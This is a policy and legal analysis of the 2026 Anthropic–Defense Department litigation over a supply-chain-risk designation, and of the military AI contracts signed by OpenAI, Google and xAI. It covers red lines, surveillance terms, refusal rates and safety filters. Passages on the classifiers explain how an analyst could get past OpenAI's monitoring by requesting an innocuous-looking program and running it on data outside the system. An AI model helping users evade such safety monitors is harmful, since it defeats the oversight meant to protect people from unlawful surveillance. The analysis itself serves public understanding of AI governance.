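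The department seems to have been alarmed by a proposal that Michael said Anthropic's leaders made at a meeting on December 4. He told the court they said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. An exception by telephone is more flexible than a flat ban, but Michael had reason to dislike it, because an officer facing incoming missiles does not have time to call the company.

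### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

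Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he considered some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

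The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this restriction.

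Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo he completed on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Michael gave four reasons why the risk had grown: the terms Anthropic insisted on, the approval role he thought it wanted, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude during active military operations. None of these was a breach of contract. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

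Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, was enacted in 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

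Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings matched these earlier decisions.

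| | Judge Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
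| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No | The department had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because Congress worded the two definitions differently. Their conclusions on free speech and fair procedure are harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events. But Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which went far beyond defense purchasing and were the most openly punitive of the measures.

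### Whether an open refusal can be a supply-chain risk

Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk is the possibility that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or how people use it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words broad dictionary meanings. "Manipulate" meant "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" meant "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition required a bad motive or secrecy, and the judges considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

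Claude's ordinary refusals meet these definitions. Anthropic controls the model's design when it trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and Claude then declines to do what a user wants, so an advertised safety feature fits the definition as well as a hidden back door does. The majority also relied on actual events. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform "as needed and intended".

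Lin found the same kind of evidence less persuasive because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered refusals on the ordinary commercial Claude, and because Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product.

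Suppose a company sells satellite images under a license for 500 users, and its software locks out the 501st. The company is controlling how its product operates and declining to allow a use, so it meets the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk. Before the department could exclude it, the secretary would also have to determine in writing that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But courts tend to defer to the military on such questions, so these requirements protect a supplier less than a narrow definition would.

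Henderson has the better argument, because on the majority's definition every software company manipulates its product by designing it. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" also comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious code, which suggests that it means something of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objected that the court had relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The wording does give the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts on its list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

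Lin thought the older law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found the department had skipped important steps. It had not discussed any less intrusive measure in its record. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

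### Punishment for speech or for a contract term

Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but the D.C. Circuit saw no connection between this advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department signed a prototype agreement with it in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January 2026 essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but thought it was fundamentally about that refusal, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

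Lin first noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the department calling them a security risk. The possibility of a designation came up only after the dispute had reached the press. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the department. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain it.

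The timing is weak evidence for either view, because Amodei refused the term and criticized it publicly in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, because he wrote that Anthropic's behavior in the press had increased the risk. It is hard to believe that speech played no part, but the department might have done the same to a company that refused quietly. The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that speech was the cause.

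At one hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Henderson did not address the free speech claim because she had already concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the designation.

### Relying on a supplier the military distrusts

The government's best argument is that the military was building its work around a model that sometimes refuses requests and whose behavior nobody can fully predict. Anthropic, which trains the model, disagreed with the department about how to use it and might add new limits to the next version. This argument does not depend on Anthropic sabotaging anything or having access to Claude after delivery, which it lacks.

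At the hearing in May, Katsas summed up the concern as "the model is unpredictable", Axios reported. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters there included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

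This worry makes sense even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to sort reports of enemy movements, and a new version is more reluctant to discuss attacks on vehicles that might be carrying civilians. The department might miss the change in testing, and the staff might discover it during a battle, when they could not easily switch models.

Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, replied that the department could stop buying Claude if it did not trust it, and that this would be less intrusive than labeling the company a security risk. Swingle answered that the department had needed to act quickly. In California, the government also argued that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of what its contractors supply. This concern is reasonable, since the department got much of its access to Claude through Palantir. But Lin pointed out that Michael's memo did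 not mention the concern, and that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other labs' models, so its case depends on whether Anthropic can be trusted. But it did not always act as though it distrusted the company. In April 2026, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

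Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the designation, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security. This argument is less convincing, because a government can need a product and still distrust its maker, and the distrust matters more as the need grows. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain, since a signed contract would not have stopped a company willing to tamper with its own model.

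### What this means for other labs' safeguards

Under either ruling, the department can refuse to buy from a lab that insists on contract limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the department keep that lab's model out of its contractors' work. A lab that insists on a red line therefore risks losing both the military and every company that sells software to it as customers.

A lab might accept "any lawful use" in the contract and train its model to refuse the uses it objects to. This would not help under the D.C. Circuit's definitions, because a trained refusal clearly controls what a product does. The majority described Anthropic's training as one of three kinds of restriction on Claude, and discussed the "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. It also mentioned that Anthropic had disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear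 or radiological weapons. The department has shown no sign of objecting to those refusals, but the definition covers them too. It also seems to cover classifiers that a lab runs itself, since they can block a request while the model is in use.

These safeguards are legal, and the department has accepted some of them from other suppliers. But a lab that keeps them now depends more on the department's tolerance. The lab could reduce this risk by disclosing before deployment what its model refuses and agreeing on a quick way to fix unintended refusals.

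Lin's ruling gives labs some protection if officials punish them for public criticism. But a future secretary could avoid her reading of the older law by using only the 2018 law, and any challenge would then go to the D.C. Circuit. The September ruling is therefore more important for other labs. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool for federal purchasing.

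Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

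### Moving classified work off Claude

In early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. The order also applied to defense contractors and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was demanding continued service from a company it had just called a security risk. The military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth announced the designation.

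The court orders did not stop the migration away from Claude. Lin's injunction expressly allowed the department to change suppliers by lawful means, and the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. The department's progress is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and the department was still using Claude in April. It is not publicly known whether the department met the September deadline.

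Replacing Claude takes longer than switching from one chatbot to another. Contractors had built it into their own products, and trade associations told Lin that some of their members would have to reengineer what they sell to the government. Instructions written for Claude may also work less well with another model.

On February 27, within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The memo leaked, and the government later submitted it to Lin's court.

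## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes", a standard that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI maintains that its technical controls, along with some limits in the contract, will still prevent the uses that both companies oppose. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "theater", but OpenAI considers it the strongest part of the deal.

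The full contract is secret. OpenAI published two paragraphs of it on February 28, 2026, the day after signing, and two more sentences on March 2. The government later released heavily redacted versions because The Intercept sued for them. OpenAI has resisted publishing more. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, promised a fuller explanation of the terms but then told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

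### How the red lines compare with the contract

OpenAI announced three red lines for its work with the department. Each is broader than the contract wording that OpenAI published to support it.

| OpenAI's red line | Closest contract wording | What the wording seems to allow |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". March: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | Under the February text, monitoring with some constraints. Under the March text, collection that nobody intended |
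| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | The model will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Directing weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores | The model will not take over high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Automating decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

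The agreement lets the department use the model for all lawful purposes, with three qualifications: the use must be consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) found little in these to restrain the department. "Applicable law" only repeats "lawful", the department decides what its operations require, and it could probably write the protocols itself. OpenAI's first agreement with the department, signed in June 2025, was much stricter. It required every use to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, Breaking Defense reported, and those policies banned developing or using weapons.

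The weapons clause is the weakest of the three limits. If the department wanted a model to control a group of armed drones that attack radar stations, the clause would forbid this only where some rule required human control of those drones. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than control, so a department lawyer could argue that the clause never applies. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that recommends targets to an officer is not acting independently. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force" when he announced the deal. His wording is closer to the contract than the red line is, since an officer can be responsible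 for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". This is hard to defend for the written terms, because Anthropic's two red lines applied even to uses the law allowed, while OpenAI's published terms mostly follow the law. The claim is more plausible for technical controls, because Anthropic had none once Claude was on a classified network.

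### Whether the contract fixes today's law in place

If the contract forbids only what the law and department policy forbid, relaxing either one also relaxes the contract. OpenAI anticipated this objection in its announcement, which said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the department must keep to current standards even if it later relaxes them. When asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

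Howard and Versweyveld argue that courts would instead read "applicable law" to include laws passed after the contract was signed. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and on Howard and Versweyveld's reading the court took this to include statutes passed later. They also point out that some international investment contracts contain a "freezing clause", which states that only the law on the date of signing applies. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already had that meaning.

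These precedents don't show that a freeze is impossible. They mainly concern governments that changed the law and then faced someone who wanted to keep the old rules. OpenAI instead worries that the rules will become looser. The department could promise to stay within stricter limits than the law requires without restricting Congress, and it makes such a promise whenever it accepts any limit in a contract.

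But that promise would have to be in the contract, and it is not in the published text. The only dated policy there is the autonomous weapons directive, cited in its January 25, 2023 version in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. At most, the citation fixes the testing standard, and Howard and Versweyveld think it only describes the directive without obliging anyone to follow it. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The surveillance terms include years only in the names of statutes, such as the "National Security Act of 1947".

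Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would be stronger evidence if the government agreed with it, but a State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The secret part of the contract could contain a clause that freezes the directive's terms, although OpenAI had every reason to publish such a clause when lawyers challenged its claim. Without one, a revision of the directive that relaxed human control would immediately relax OpenAI's weapons clause too.

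### Tracing Americans through purchased location data

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought access to Americans' locations without a warrant, and the department told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this. When someone asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the department analyze commercially available data at scale, she answered that the department "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that she was wrong. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that current law allows such purchases.

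The department apparently wanted to keep this option. A person familiar with its talks with AI companies told The Verge that the department would not back down on collecting and analyzing bulk data on Americans, according to a techyes repost of the article.

Suppose an analyst at a regional military command has bought the location records of 50 million phones. Each record contains a device number, a time and coordinates. The analyst wants to know which Americans visited a foreign consulate in Houston last spring, and asks the model to find every phone that was there for more than an hour and the address where each one is located at night.

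Under the February wording, the model could probably carry out the request. Its purpose is lawful if the department's lawyers are right about purchased data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but no independent court has decided whether this applies to records the government buys, according to *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026). The contract refers to directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", and an interest in a consulate's visitors should meet that requirement. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" may not apply, because the search is limited to one building and one season, though EFF, a digital rights group, asked who would decide what "unconstrained" means.

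OpenAI renegotiated the agreement within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supporting Anthropic's position. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The March wording forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. It adds that the department understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

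On an ordinary reading, the analyst's request now breaks the contract. The analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, and the address where a phone stays at night is usually enough to identify its owner. This is an improvement on the February text, which didn't mention purchased data.

The department could still argue that searching data it already holds is not "surveillance". Laperruque notes that the government has long maintained that the word refers only to collecting information. That argument is weaker here because the March text also covers "tracking" and the "use" of data, but the published terms define none of these words. A lawyer could claim that tracking means following someone over time, which a single search does not do. The second sentence also records what "the Department understands", which is a slightly odd way to write a prohibition.

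If the analyst instead asks for the movements of the consulate's foreign staff and everyone they met, the results will include Americans whom nobody set out to find. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and generally consider it legal. It can involve many people. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans without targeting any of them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warned that without a definition covering such foreseeable results, the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition". The March wording therefore probably allows an analyst to obtain Americans' movements through a request about foreigners, even though it probably bars asking for them directly.

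The March wording may not be in force. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it, and the latest contract version the government has released is from February 27. HigherGov shows a March 31 change to the record of OpenAI's agreement, which might be the signed amendment or routine paperwork.

OpenAI also said in March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This would exclude some of the biggest users of surveillance data, but OpenAI did not quote a contract clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would keep the tools from agencies whose analysis the military needed in the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral observer,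 because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

Even a binding exclusion would not apply to the analyst in Houston's case, who works for a military command. Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could have such an analyst run a search for it, or use the model through a joint task force. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the department's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board, used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA.

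### What the technical safeguards could detect

OpenAI responds to most of these objections by saying that it does not rely on the contract alone. It describes four other safeguards: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety stack, the stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI claims that these safeguards will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The evidence for all four comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

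Cloud-only deployment means that the model stays in a data center and the department gets no copy to install on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The argument holds for a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working connection could take instructions from a model in the cloud, and officers could load a drone with a target list that the model wrote earlier. The main value of cloud deployment, which detects nothing by itself, is that requests must pass through servers where OpenAI's other safeguards can operate.

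The classifiers are the most promising safeguard, since they can block a request before the model answers it. In the consulate example, a classifier would have a good chance of catching the words "find where these Americans live". It would do worse if the analyst left out nationality and pasted in device numbers and coordinates, although coordinates in Houston would be a fairly strong hint that the people are American. It might catch nothing if the analyst asked for a short program, similar to those delivery companies write, that groups location records by where each phone spends the night. The analyst could then run the program outside OpenAI's system on the records from the 50 million phones, and the classifier would never process that data.

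Legality is also hard to judge from text. A classifier cannot detect whether a lawyer approved a search, or whether a target list goes to an officer for review or straight to a weapon. OpenAI will block a lot of legitimate intelligence work if it blocks everything that might cross a red line, but it will verify little if it blocks only the obvious cases.

Updates will probably be slower than on OpenAI's public service, because someone has to bring new software into a classified network. OpenAI has not published an update schedule or said who receives the classifiers' alerts. Who receives them matters because OpenAI can check that its red lines are being followed only if its staff can read the logs on the classified side, which Anthropic cannot do for Claude Gov. Some of the safeguards may not have existed when OpenAI signed, since Altman wrote on February 27 that the company "will build"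 them.

Cleared employees can notice things that software misses, such as an officer explaining what a request is for. OpenAI promised that engineers would help the government and that safety researchers would be "in the loop". The Intercept found that the February 27 version of the contract confirms the engineers' role. It provides for OpenAI staff to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They may be sent to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

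These engineers are there mainly to make the system useful, and reporting violations is not among their duties in the released passages. An engineer at a headquarters might well hear about a questionable use there. But the department has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and a clearance does not entitle anyone to see every operation. An employee who found a violation could tell cleared colleagues at OpenAI, but probably not the public.

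### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

If OpenAI's classifier blocks an analyst's lawful search, both sides seem to have a case under the contract. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over the safety stack. OpenAI has not quoted any clause that gives it this discretion. Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, asked which provision controls, and the answer is not in the published text.

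Hegseth's January memorandum objected to usage policy constraints, and Tillipman thinks this objection could reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman seemed aware of the pressure at a staff meeting in March, where he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", but expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted. OpenAI may therefore be able to keep its safety stack only as long as its models are better than those of a more compliant supplier.

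OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms, "as with any contract". But under a prototype agreement, OpenAI has only the termination rights it negotiated, and it has not published them. Termination also could not prevent the violation that prompted it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. The administration might do the same with OpenAI's models.

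OpenAI could act faster by having a classifier block the forbidden use while the rest of the service keeps running. This is an advantage over Anthropic's position if OpenAI has the control it describes.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

A model can be limited by outside systems that block requests and by training, which determines what the model itself refuses. In September 2026 The Intercept published part of version P00003 of the contract, which suggested that the department also wanted OpenAI to change what its models refuse. One task, headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", covered national security problems. The document defined Mission Models as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

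OpenAI and the department both say this was a draft. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the department had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed agreement did not include it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed" to such a requirement.

The government's handling of the document made this harder to believe. The Intercept had requested only signed, final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Defense Department confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a department official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document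 "was not the final version" and that the department would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date.

OpenAI and the government both signed a paper on February 6 agreeing to the contents of P00003, so a final version exists. The dispute is over whether the released text is that version. OpenAI's denial is probably true, because it is specific, the department supports it, and the correct document would disprove it if it were false. The department's own denial is narrower. Its spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be accurate even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained it.

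Neither side disputes that the department asked for a model that refuses as little as possible. The obvious reason is that OpenAI's models often refuse military requests. The Intercept found that ordinary ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for a drone strike, and GPT 5.2 refused about 95% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's tests.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The wording doesn't go that far. A lab can train a model to refuse less and still run classifiers around it, and a "minimal refusal" model might still refuse to help with a biological weapon. But the classifiers have much more to catch when the model rarely refuses. OpenAI's public assurances don't rule out such a model. It promised not to supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" versions and refused to remove "key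 technical safeguards", but a model with safety training could still accept many requests that ChatGPT would decline.

The next version, P00004, which both sides signed on February 27, put OpenAI's models on classified networks. It has a task with the same heading about refining Mission Models, so the department was still paying for work on special models after OpenAI says it rejected the refusal language. The government redacted the task's entire description, so outsiders cannot tell how P00004 defines a Mission Model or whether it sets any target for refusals.

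P00004 also contains the blacked-out section headed "System Oversight". It might give OpenAI control of the safety stack and access to logs, or it might equally describe how the department oversees the system, with no role for OpenAI. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI negotiated better terms.

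The corrected P00003 does not appear to have become public by early December 2026. It should show whether OpenAI ever agreed to "minimal refusal rates", but not what the department ordered three weeks later in P00004. For that, the government would have to lift its redactions to P00004.

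## Google, xAI and the other classified agreements of 2026

xAI and Google also accepted the standard that Anthropic refused. xAI agreed to put its model, Grok, on classified networks a few days before OpenAI signed, and Google followed on April 27, 2026. On May 1 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Google. Apart from OpenAI, none of the eight appears to have published any of its contract, so outsiders rely on leaks and brief official statements for the other seven.

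### Google's terms

Google amended the July 2025 prototype agreement under which the department was already using Gemini on unclassified systems, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of the amendment, relying at least partly on an unnamed source. Reuters said in a story published by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report.

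Other evidence supports parts of this account. Google's public sector unit confirmed that an amendment existed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed to CNBC that the department was expanding its use of Gemini. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cited a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" standard, and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* attributed similar wording to people who knew the deal.

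| Subject | Term reported by The Information | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | Sources cited by Axios and GigaLaw |
| Surveillance and weapons | The system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google's public statement is similar but does not describe the contract |
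| Operations | Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions | None |
| Safeguards | Google helps to adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | None |

### Why "should not" is weaker than "shall not"

If a contract says the government "shall not" use a model for mass surveillance, doing so is a breach, and the lab can seek whatever remedy the contract or the law provides. Google's wording, "not intended for," only describes the product's purpose. A household ladder might be labeled as not intended for commercial use. A builder who climbs it has broken no promise, but may find it harder to sue the manufacturer after a fall. The wording could similarly help Google if Gemini contributed to a disastrous strike.

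"Should not be used for" is closer to a prohibition, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, argued that it "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", as quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. He is probably right, because contract drafters normally use "shall" or "will" to create a duty. OpenAI's weapons clause, for example, uses "will not".

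Google's clause covers more than OpenAI's. It mentions target selection, whereas OpenAI's published clause restricts only a model that directs weapons independently, and only where a rule requires human control. With a firmer verb, Google's limit on weapons might have been stricter than OpenAI's. The Information reported that during the negotiations Google proposed contract language to prevent both uses. It is unclear whether the company asked for a binding promise and failed to get one.

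The clause is also ambiguous because its final condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control", might apply only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the contract doesn't even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as an official supervises it. The department would also presumably judge what counts as "appropriate".

The veto clause gives the department what it had wanted from Anthropic, which it accused of seeking an approval role in military operations. The clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so Google may be able to object to an illegal one. But Google would first have to learn about the decision, and none of the reported terms gives it a way to monitor use.

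### Adjusting a filter and retraining a model

Google agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as quoted in Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*. The quoted wording may be The Information's paraphrase rather than the contract's text, so small differences in phrasing shouldn't carry much weight. But it matters a good deal whether the provision covers only filters or also the model itself.

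Suppose a military planner asks Gemini which of nine bridges to destroy to delay an armored division. A classifier scores the request at 0.8 for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blocks everything above 0.5. Google could raise the limit to 0.95 for the department, which might take an engineer a few minutes. The change would not affect other customers, and Google could easily reverse it.

The request would then reach Gemini, which might still refuse because of its training. To change that, Google would have to train the model further, perhaps on similar requests paired with useful answers, and the department would have to test the new version. Training the model to help with bridges might also make it more willing to help with other kinds of violence that nobody had discussed.

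The phrase "settings and filters" fits the change to the limit much better than it fits further training. Bullock interpreted the term more broadly, as an apparent duty to remove "any technical safeguards" that stop the department from taking lawful actions. Those could include refusals that Google trained into the model. The public evidence doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

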